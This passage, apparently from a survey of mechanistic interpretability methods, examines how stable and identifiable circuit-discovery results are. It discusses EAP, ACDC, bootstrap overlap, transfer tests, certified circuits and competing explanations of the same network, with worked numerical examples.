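Exact scoring takes two runs per edge per prompt, or about 160 million runs for Pythia 1.4B and 1,000 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates every score from two forward runs and one backward run, by multiplying the change in each edge's activation by a gradient. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and original inputs. Another method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time and leaves an edge out if the model's output hardly changes.

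The researcher therefore has at least five choices to perturb:

| Choice | Some options |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Wording, order of the names, language |
| Sample | Bootstrap resamples, or new prompts from the same generator |
| Intervention | Patch with the corrupted value, the average value, zero or noise |
| Scoring rule | Exact patching, EAP or EAP-IG; mean or median over prompts |
| Threshold | Number of edges to keep, or the largest acceptable change in output |

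### How much circuits vary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Maxime Méloux, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard varied these choices systematically, citing Yu and Kumbier in support of the approach. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, and completing a year with a later one ("greater-than"). For each model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples, reran EAP-IG on each and calculated the Jaccard overlap of every pair of circuits. They also tried newly generated data sets and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

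| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New data from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb task. A bootstrap sample also contains fewer distinct prompts, so the method has less information. Overlap was lower for the Llama models than for GPT-2 small.

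An edge's effect differs between prompts, which is part of the problem. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often about half its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce this spread to between 5% and 10% of the mean, so clearly important edges should stay in the circuit when the prompts are resampled. Edges close to the cut-off can still enter or leave the circuit, and a large circuit has many of them.

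Changing the method had a greater effect. The researchers ran seven configurations on the same data and compared each circuit with the median one. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, six of the seven circuits were about equally accurate, with errors of 0.19 or 0.20. One of these six had 10 edges and shared only 3 of them with the 28-edge median circuit, an overlap of 0.086. Another had an overlap of 0.571, but all 16 of its edges were in the median circuit, so the two configurations differed only in how many edges they included.

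The IOI results for the same model are harder to interpret. The overlap was as low as 0.071, but each of these circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. It makes sense to screen circuits for prediction too, because we can learn little about the model from disagreement among circuits that don't reproduce its behaviour.

The choice of intervention also affects the circuit. When the researchers corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the word embeddings, the circuit for GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise. They recommend testing several noise levels and disclosing and justifying every setting. They also recommend reporting the average overlap between circuits and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Because large circuits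 overlap more by chance, reports should also include the overlap between random circuits of the same size.

Stability also depends on what is compared. *CircuitKIT* (2026) selected whole components instead of edges, and its circuits had overlaps of 0.80–0.92 across three seeds for every model and task tested. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compared circuits from two samples of examples and found edge overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks. The directions it derived from those circuits to steer the model were much more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. A researcher who only wants to steer the model may therefore not need to find the same edges every time.

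*CIRCUS* (2026) measures this variation by counting how often each edge appears across a family of configurations, then sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise. Like Yu and Kumbier's pooled score for variables, these frequencies describe only the configurations the analyst chose.

### Making repeated runs affordable

In one study of 75 circuits, the full ACDC procedure took about 736 GPU hours, which limited the researchers to three repetitions per condition and made a hundred bootstrap runs infeasible.

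Yu's group has worked on this problem. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, extended the method behind ACD to transformers. For each attention head, they split the activation into its average, $\gamma$, and its deviation from the average, $\beta$. They then follow both parts through the later layers, with new rules for attention. The head's relevance to a set of later components $T$ is

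$$R=\sum_{t\in T}\frac{\lVert\beta_t\rVert_1}{\lVert\gamma_t\rVert_1}$$

where $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ are the two parts on arrival at component $t$. The search starts at the model's output, finds the most relevant heads, drops any that make the circuit worse, and then looks for the heads that feed the remaining ones.

This took seconds, about as long as EAP, while ACDC took hours. On IOI, greater-than and a Python documentation-completion task, the method ranked heads from manually identified circuits above other heads 97% of the time on average. It also reproduced the full model's performance with fewer heads than EAP needed. For IOI, it needed 0.4% of the model's nodes, counting each head separately at each position in the prompt. Its circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when those contained about 60% of the model.

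Hsu and colleagues point out that the hand-made circuits were still more faithful than theirs at the same size. Their circuits also leave out MLP blocks, and the relevance score doesn't show whether a head helps or hinders the answer. A fast method still needs a stability check, but its speed makes the check practical. At 30 seconds a circuit, 100 bootstrap runs take under an hour, compared with almost two weeks at three hours a circuit.

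### When the method is at fault

More data or a better scoring rule should make a circuit more stable if it changes because of sampling noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in vision transformers did become steadily more stable as the number of images increased.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces some of the noise to EAP-IG, which gives every step between the corrupted and the original input the same weight. Suppose an edge's activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps and rises to 1 during the second, while the gradient is 4 in the first step and 1 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 2.5. But the activation didn't move while the gradient was 4. The paper's own method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

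$$\sum_k g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)=4\times 0+1\times 1=1$$

Circuits that CEAP found from different samples overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more, with similar faithfulness. At least some of the earlier instability therefore came from the scoring.

Faithfulness scores can also mislead. Researchers often divide the circuit's effect by the full model's effect on the same prompt, which can give an extreme score when the model's effect is small. If the model's preference shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21, although the shifts differ by only 0.20. The paper found that most of the extreme scores for single prompts arose this way, so they were not evidence of a bad circuit.

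### When the model uses several mechanisms

CEAP did not remove the variation caused by rewording. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. This variation poses a practical risk. In the same paper, the researchers patched a circuit from one prompt to make the model favour plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

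This result does not necessarily conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, because the two studies measured different kinds of circuits. The higher figure comes from circuits averaged over whole data sets, and the lower one from circuits for single prompts. An averaged circuit can stay the same even if each prompt uses only part of it.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, examined what differs between prompts. Their method traces a circuit for one prompt at a time. For each attention head, it finds the earlier components, and the specific directions in their output (called signals), that cause the head to attend to a particular word. They traced IOI prompts with 15 wordings. Half of the prompts named the recipient first and half second.

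The circuits formed two clusters in GPT-2 small, based on the order of the names, and many smaller clusters in Pythia 160M, based on the wording. Both GPT-2 clusters used the same head to copy the right name into the answer, but the head received different signals in each. When the recipient came second, earlier heads marked that name with a signal that a language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. When the recipient came first, the signals were more general cues about repetition and structure. A researcher comparing only the lists of heads would have missed much of this difference.

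The descriptions are suggestive at best, since a language model both wrote and judged them. Under the paper's criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% of those in Gemma 2 2B were. The clusters don't depend on the descriptions.

### A transfer test

Circuits with different edges can share the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for this by running circuits on prompts that hadn't been used to find them. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, added a mixed control condition, and ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models.

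Circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, only 15.4% of all the edges found appeared in every condition, and the average overlap between two circuits was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 across bands. A researcher with one circuit per band could easily have mistaken the variation between runs for specialisation.

They then took the edges found in only one band and added them to the edges shared by all conditions. If those extra edges were specialised, they should help mainly with words from their own band. Transfer efficiency measures whether they do:

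$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on other bands}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the edges' own band}}$$

A value of 1 means that the edges help equally everywhere. The values ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The same tests detected the difference in the six models where separate experiments confirmed that the two rules used different components. The researchers also found that the usual way of testing circuits is too lenient. It keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which raised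 accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The transfer test can mislead if the circuits differ in size. In the largest model, circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words, which would explain the difference in scores even if the model used the same mechanism for both.

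A researcher with unstable circuits can therefore discard the unfaithful ones first, then check whether more prompts or better scoring make the rest more similar. If circuits still differ much more between conditions than between repeated runs, she can test each on the other's prompts. If circuits of similar size fail to transfer, that is good evidence of several mechanisms. If they transfer well, the edges probably differ because the model has redundant routes, and it is then unclear whether any one circuit can be called the right one. Mahale's circuits are a less clear case because they were more stable than random circuits of the same size, but agreement between their behaviour was barely above chance (0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

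### Stability as a property of the model

A model that uses a different mechanism for each variation of a task may fail on new variations. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, therefore uses the stability of circuits to judge the model instead of the method. Sun keeps a score for every edge instead of applying a threshold. The score is the change in performance when that edge is removed, and the full list of scores is a "soft circuit". Sun divides a task into subtasks and calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the soft circuits for each pair of subtasks. A model is stable if the average correlation is high.

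Gemma 2 2B added pairs of numbers with one to eight digits each, which gave 64 subtasks. At a correlation cut-off of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the answer. The model was also more accurate when the first number was longer, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

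Different circuits are sometimes appropriate. Sun had phi-1.5 evaluate logical expressions with and without parentheses. Parentheses don't change the answer in expressions built only from "not", "True" and "False", but the model used significantly different circuits when parentheses were added, and its accuracy fell by 40%. Parentheses can change the answer in expressions that include "and". The model also used different circuits for these, but its accuracy held up. Low stability is therefore a warning sign only when the subtasks should have the same solution.

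In a third experiment, asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step about sports questions raised their accuracy and the stability of their circuits. These results show that stability and accuracy often go together, but each task involved only one or two models. A stronger test would be to calculate stability for many new models and use it to predict which will generalise, as Li and colleagues did with attention patterns in 270 networks. Spearman's correlation also gives the same weight to all of Gemma's roughly 79,000 edges, most of which probably don't matter for addition.

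Sun's measure treats two edge sets as different even if they carry out the same algorithm, because Sun considers a model with duplicate mechanisms needlessly complex. This is a reasonable way to judge the model, but we can't conclude from low stability that the model uses different algorithms.

### Triangulation across languages

Translation changes nearly every token in a prompt and keeps the meaning. Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses it to decide whether to accept a circuit. The researcher first collects a reference family, a set of prompts that differ in wording or language but should produce the same behaviour. She accepts the circuit only if it meets three conditions:

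- **Necessity:** removing the circuit makes the behaviour worse.
- **Sufficiency:** patching the circuit's activations into another run transfers the behaviour.
- **Invariance:** both effects keep the same direction, and remain large enough, across the whole family.

A circuit that passes the first two tests in English but fails them in Spanish is rejected as a general account of the behaviour. Long proposes this as a standard that could prove a claim false, and provides a protocol for trying it on several models, languages and tasks.

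There is some evidence that circuits can pass these checks. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, isolated mechanisms in one language and transferred them to others. The transfer worked consistently in four models for three grammatical constructions, including verb agreement and the gender of pronouns.

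Whether a circuit passes a stability check may depend on how finely the researcher describes it. Franco and colleagues traced IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and found that a multilingual model reused the same components, but often with signals specific to one language. A claim about components could therefore pass the check even if a claim about signals failed. The circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. They differed more between less closely related languages, although six pairs of languages are only weak evidence for this.

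The rule can also reject a correct description. GPT-2's circuit for prompts that name the recipient second would fail if the family also included prompts that name the recipient first. The researcher should keep the description but limit her claim to the prompts it covers.

### Certified Circuits

All the checks so far try a sample of possible changes. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead give a guarantee about every possible small change to the data set. Their method works with any procedure for finding circuits. For a set of crocodile photographs, it has three steps:

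1. Delete each photograph with probability 0.6, which leaves about 40% of them. Do this 1,000 times.
2. Find a circuit from each of the reduced sets.
3. Count the votes for each component. If it is clearly in more than 95% of the circuits, certify it as in. If it is clearly absent from more than 95%, certify it as out. Otherwise abstain, and leave it out of the final circuit.

This resembles Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection, with a guarantee added. Suppose someone replaces one photograph. In 60% of the reduced sets, random deletion would have removed that photograph anyway, so the circuit is the same as before. The replacement can therefore affect at most 40% of the votes. A component that had 95% of the votes still has at least 55%, which is a majority. With two replacements, both photographs disappear in only 36% of the sets, and support could fall to 31%. In general, the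 guarantee covers

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements, where $\tau$ is the required share of votes and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deletion. The values above give $r=1$. Because the votes come from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues say the decision is guaranteed not to change, but their formula guarantees only that it keeps a majority of the votes. For example, a procedure might include a component unless one particular photograph is present. Without the photograph, the component gets every vote. Adding the photograph lowers its share to 60%, so under the 95% rule the decision would change from inclusion to abstention.

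The guarantee is also narrow in the main image experiments, where it covers only one replaced photograph, a far smaller change than a bootstrap sample. Deleting 99% of the examples would raise $r$ to 59, the largest value reported, but it would leave each run with only 1% of the data, so the data set would have to be large.

The table gives the best accuracy each method reached at any circuit size. The image results are for ResNet-101, with circuits found on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the text results are for GPT-2 small.

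| Test data | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Share of network kept, ordinary | Share of network kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-C (degraded images) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-A (images that often fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

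The text results are more convincing, because the certified circuits match the model's accuracy with far fewer edges. The image results need more caution because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%, so they must have disagreed on at least 87% of the pictures. The circuits may be good at detecting their classes, but they don't describe what the network does with those pictures.

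For digital watches, many of the neurons left out by abstention responded to hands and wrists, which the researchers regard as spurious cues. Leaving these neurons out is sensible for a claim about watches, but if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, the certified circuit omits part of how it does so.

The researchers could store and reuse most of the calculations, so 1,000 votes took only about 2.4 times as long as finding one circuit.

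### Guarantees about nearby inputs

Two other papers keep the circuit or attention head fixed and certify its behaviour over a continuous range of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) certifies that a circuit agrees with the whole network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies what an attention head attends to.

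| Certificate | What can change | What it guarantees | Cost and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | Up to $r$ examples in the data set | Certified components keep a majority of votes | About 2.4 times one ordinary run; tested up to GPT-2 small |
| Hadad and colleagues | The input, or the values that replace the rest of the network, within a set range | The circuit's output stays close to the network's | Many calls to a verifier; small vision networks |
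| Zhang and colleagues | Every token's embedding, by a small amount | The head keeps attending most to the same token, for example | About 45 minutes per sample on GPT-2 medium |

Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. A verifier, like the one Ladner and Althoff used for SAEs, then tries to prove that

$$\lVert \text{circuit}(z)-\text{network}(z)\rVert\le\delta$$

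for every input $z$ within a chosen distance of the original examples. A second version allows the patched values to vary, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice such as zero or the average. Circuits that other methods found by testing sample inputs could lose their agreement with the network after tiny changes.

The number of calls to the verifier depends on how small the researcher wants the circuit to be. For 1,000 components, trying to remove each one once takes 1,000 calls. Repeating this until no single component can be removed may take up to a million. Even then the circuit may not be as small as possible, because two components can cancel each other out, so that removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does not. A binary search needs about ten calls, but guarantees only that at least one component is essential.

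Zhang and colleagues applied their method to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, both of which earlier researchers had labelled as detectors of repeated words. On 60 unaltered IOI prompts, head 0.10 behaved as expected every time and head 0.1 did so 36 times. When every number in the embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified head 0.10 on all 60 prompts and head 0.1 on only one. At 0.002 it certified neither head. The heads differed much more in certification at 0.0005 than in their behaviour on the unaltered prompts, though that behaviour already gave some reason to doubt that they were alike.

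A head without a certificate may still be stable. On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might be stable. Beyond the first layer, the main results rely on an error estimate from sampling, with a safety margin, so they are not full mathematical guarantees.

The neighbourhoods are also very small. By the researchers' calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest single-token substitution. No other real prompt lies inside such a neighbourhood, so the certificate can't show whether a head would behave the same way on a reworded sentence.

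## What a stable and predictive interpretation does not establish

A circuit that holds up under new prompts, samples and scoring rules may still not be the explanation, even if the researcher did every check competently. The same is true of a gene list that holds up under new patients and models. Readers are likely to treat such results as the explanation once they have passed these checks.

### An error that every dataset and model shares

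Suppose gene A has no effect on the biologist's target gene. Both become more active while a tissue sample waits to be frozen, and no laboratory records how long the wait was. Let $H$ be the waiting time, in standard deviations from its average. The activity of gene A and of the target gene $Y$ is then

$$A=H+e_1,\qquad Y=H+e_2$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise, each with a variance of 0.25. Each gene's activity has a variance of 1.25, and the correlation between them is 1/1.25, or 0.8. A regression of $Y$ on $A$ gives a coefficient of 0.8, and with 120 patients a 90% bootstrap interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.89. A random forest will rank A highly too, because A does carry information about $Y$. Another laboratory's samples will confirm the finding if its waiting times vary as much. But if the biologist lowers A by one unit in an experiment, the regression predicts that $Y$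 will fall by 0.8, and nothing happens.

More patients would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Her control doesn't help either, because samples of the same tissue waited different lengths of time before freezing. She would have to shuffle among samples with the same waiting time, but nobody recorded the waiting times. The correlation would disappear in data from a laboratory that froze every sample immediately, which would expose the error, but she would look for such a laboratory only if she already suspected the delay before freezing.

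Yu and Kumbier accept that stability and prediction can't rule this out. They write that causality implies predictability and stability over many experimental conditions, "but not vice versa". They point to two lines of research that can help. In the first, called "invariance", researchers look for relationships that keep predicting well across experimental interventions, which change things that resampling leaves alone. In the second, sensitivity analysis, they calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain a result away. In this example, the factor's correlations with the two genes would have to multiply to 0.8. Neither can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.8, and few unmeasured factors are that closely tied to both genes. If the genes' correlation were 0.2, a factor that had a correlation of 0.45 with each gene would be enough.

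### Many explanations that fit equally well

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if data could determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They used networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and test each one.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to give an algorithm made of logic gates and say which neurons carry each gate's value. At least two algorithms would work:

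- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two algorithms always give the same answer but take different steps to reach it. For example, when both inputs are 1, the first algorithm has an intermediate value of 1 for "A or B", while both intermediate values in the second are 0.

Méloux and colleagues first listed every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could assign logic gates to the neurons of each circuit in an average of 535.8 ways, which made 45,543 interpretations in all. They then started from the two algorithms and looked for neurons whose values they could swap between runs with exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even an intervention test, which is stricter than checking outputs, did not rule out either algorithm.

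The same neuron can be interpreted in different ways, partly because a researcher has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.2 the neuron computes "or", and with 0.6 it computes "and".

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

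Many of these explanations probably differ only in details, such as one extra neuron, so the totals exaggerate how much they disagree. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from the noise added in training), which constrain a network much less than ordinary language does. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute up to four gates at once, so fewer explanations may fit richer behaviour. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

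Similar disagreements have occurred in published research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations appeared valid.

PCS can reveal such a conflict if the analyst varies the candidate algorithm along with her other choices. If she tests only one algorithm, she may find it in every network she trains, while a colleague who tests only the other may find that one just as consistently. Both would then report a stable and predictive result.

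One of two ways forward that Méloux and colleagues suggest is to stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. This suits an engineer who wants to steer a model, since she can use any explanation that works. It is less suitable for an auditor, because explanations that make the same predictions on every test so far may make different ones about a situation the auditor can't test.

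Researchers who want a unique explanation could add criteria. An obvious one is to prefer the smallest circuit, but more than one explanation still remained in the experiments when this was applied. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. A stricter rule would require an explanation to cover all the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They accept that uniqueness may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions.

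### Looking for what the explanations share

If several explanations fit, a researcher can look for what they have in common, but she needs a way to tell whether two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test compares two networks without requiring researchers to first work out what algorithm either uses.

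They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check how often a variant's internal activity is closer to another variant of the same network than to a variant of the other network. If this happens in a share $p$ of comparisons, the score is

$$1-|2p-1|$$

If both networks use the same algorithm, the variants should be impossible to tell apart, so $p$ should be about 0.5 and the score about 1. If a variant is always closer to its own kind, the score is 0.

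To check the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, with different architectures and weights. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01, so the test also gives some idea of how different two algorithms are.

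Sun and Toneva then applied their test to language models on the indirect-object task (choosing between "Anna" and "Tom"). Earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The low score between families fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in their training data and architecture, which could make their activity less alike even if the algorithm were the same. The test also relied on circuits that other researchers had already found, because Sun and Toneva needed to know which components they could safely alter.

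Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tries to extract the shared part. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a network's activity. The network still performs the task with only those directions, and does no better than chance without them.

Schiffman trained three small transformers from different seeds to predict the next symbol in a random sequence built from four symbols, where each symbol depends only on the one before. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common, and their three-dimensional cores lay nearly at right angles to one another. Yet after a suitable change of coordinates, the correlation between their activity was about 0.99.

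To describe what a core does, Schiffman fitted a matrix $M$ that predicts the core's next state $z_{t+1}$ from its current state $z_t$. If another network stores the same information in different coordinates, $w=Sz$, the rule becomes

$$z_{t+1}=Mz_t\quad\Rightarrow\quad w_{t+1}=(SMS^{-1})\,w_t$$

The entries of the matrix change, but its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions, do not. For example,

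$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.35&0.15\\0.15&0.35\end{pmatrix}$$

look different, but both have the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.2. In all three networks, the eigenvalues closely matched those of the process that generated the sequences.

This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because any activity that records the current symbol, in any coordinates, will produce the same eigenvalues. An untrained network may do that too, so it would be a useful control.

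The results for large language models are stronger evidence. In each of six models from four families, Schiffman found a single direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the activity along this direction reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The prompts' positions along the direction had correlations of 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman allowed for whether the nouns in each prompt were singular or plural, so the models shared more than that distinction.

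What the networks share depends on how detailed the description is, as with circuits in different languages. Schiffman also trained three networks to add numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock. All three did it by rotation but used different sets of rotations, so a claim about a particular rotation is true of only some of them. An engineer who wants to edit one network needs to know which rotations it uses.

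Schiffman calls necessity, sufficiency and control "an incomplete vocabulary for describing mechanism". A researcher may know that a direction controls the verb without knowing how the network found the subject. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistake about the world.

### Depth and simplicity

The claim that a language model completes the indirect-object sentences with whichever name appears only once could predict nearly every answer and hold across new wordings, seeds and models. It may be all that someone needs as a description of the behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the model finds the name. PCS gives no grounds for rejecting the claim as shallow, because the researcher chooses what it must predict.

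PCS favors simplicity only indirectly. Under PCS, researchers interpret only what accurate models share, which Yu and Kumbier describe as an implicit use of Occam's razor. But what these models share may still be complicated, and Yu and Kumbier count a complex model's accuracy and stability together as a justification for its complexity. PCS also has no rule for choosing between a short and a long description of the same stable result.

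Some researchers have proposed standards that address these gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a mechanistic explanation to meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself, not the tools or sampling method around it.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist inside the network.
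- **Causal-mechanistic:** it traces each step from cause to effect without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

The claim about the name that appears once is falsifiable but fails the causal-mechanistic condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match.

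Their other paper adds criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science for choosing between explanations that meet these conditions. The table compares the main criteria with PCS.

| Virtue | Meaning | Does PCS check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the observations used to build the explanation | Yes, but it relies more on held-out data |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts observations made later | Yes |
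| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that could fail | Yes |
| Simplicity | Has few parts or a short description | Only indirectly |
| Unification | Connects observations that seemed separate | No |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles about networks | No |
| Being hard to vary | No small edit improves the balance of fit and complexity | No |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the last virtue from the physicist David Deutsch and define it with the score

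$$\log \text{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers the score. Suppose a researcher adds an exception to her account of a circuit for prompts that mention a park. If the exception takes 20 bits to write down and improves the fit by only 3 bits, the score falls by 17, and she should leave it out.

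To test whether an explanation is hard to vary, a researcher edits the explanation and keeps the data fixed, whereas a stability check repeats the analysis with other data or choices. A different explanation may therefore do better on the next sample, even if the first was hard to vary on the original one. The virtues in the table don't include holding up under a new seed or sample, so PCS supplies a test that the framework lacks. The framework adds a reason to prefer one of two equally stable explanations. It also identifies a weakness of current work on circuits, which mostly explains one behaviour at a time and seldom looks for principles that cover several.

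### Checking every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn the demand for matching steps into four measurable conditions, which they call axioms. They treat an explanation as a small program and translate between its symbols and the network's activity. One condition is that after each step $i$,

$$\Pr\big[\text{translated network state}_i=\text{program state}_i\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

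where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. Another applies the same test to each step separately. The remaining two replace parts of the network with the matching parts of the program and check that the output stays the same. The whole chain needs its own test because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong 5% of the time, the final state could be wrong half the time.

Palumbo and colleagues applied this to a transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. They concluded that it tries combinations of true and false, using 34 neurons that respond to different combinations. In their simple description of these neurons, a neuron becomes active if any combination on its list makes the formula true. Their detailed description uses decision trees and allows some combinations to reduce a neuron's activity.

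| Description of the neurons | Error in the final output | Error in the neurons' states |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.3% | 30.9% |
| Detailed | 1.3% | 18.2% |

The simple description predicts the output better but describes the neurons' states less accurately. An analyst who screened descriptions only by how well they predict outputs would choose the simple one, even if her claim was about what the neurons do.

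The error rates in the axioms depend on the analyst's settings, a weakness that PCS can help with. In a network that did modular addition, an explanation's intermediate step matched perfectly under one method of grouping the network's values, but the measured error was 100% when Palumbo and colleagues rounded the values to one decimal place instead. In the logic network, they represented an active neuron by a value well above the threshold for activity. Without this amplification, the detailed description's output error rose from 1.3% to about 25%. They report these results openly, but the axioms don't require anyone to try other settings.

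A researcher can combine the two standards by using the axioms' error rates as her target and changes to the settings as her perturbations. PCS allows this, and Rewolinski and Yu describe PCS as a research programme that is still evolving. Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

### Whether a model's internals show what it believes

Some researchers want to describe what a model believes or wants, as well as its mechanisms. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues for interpreting AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that current methods for looking inside models are too fragile to settle such questions. They don't cite PCS, but their objection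 applies to any claim based on a stable and predictive probe.

Friedman and Duede criticise research in which a probe learns to separate true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity. Researchers take the probe's readings as evidence of belief if they are accurate and consistent, apply across topics, and influence the model's answers. Friedman and Duede point out that the probe might be tracking something that usually coincides with truth, such as what experts widely believe. Suppose truth and expert opinion agree on 980 of 1,000 test sentences. A probe that tracks only expert opinion will score 98%, and the same error may occur with every seed and model.

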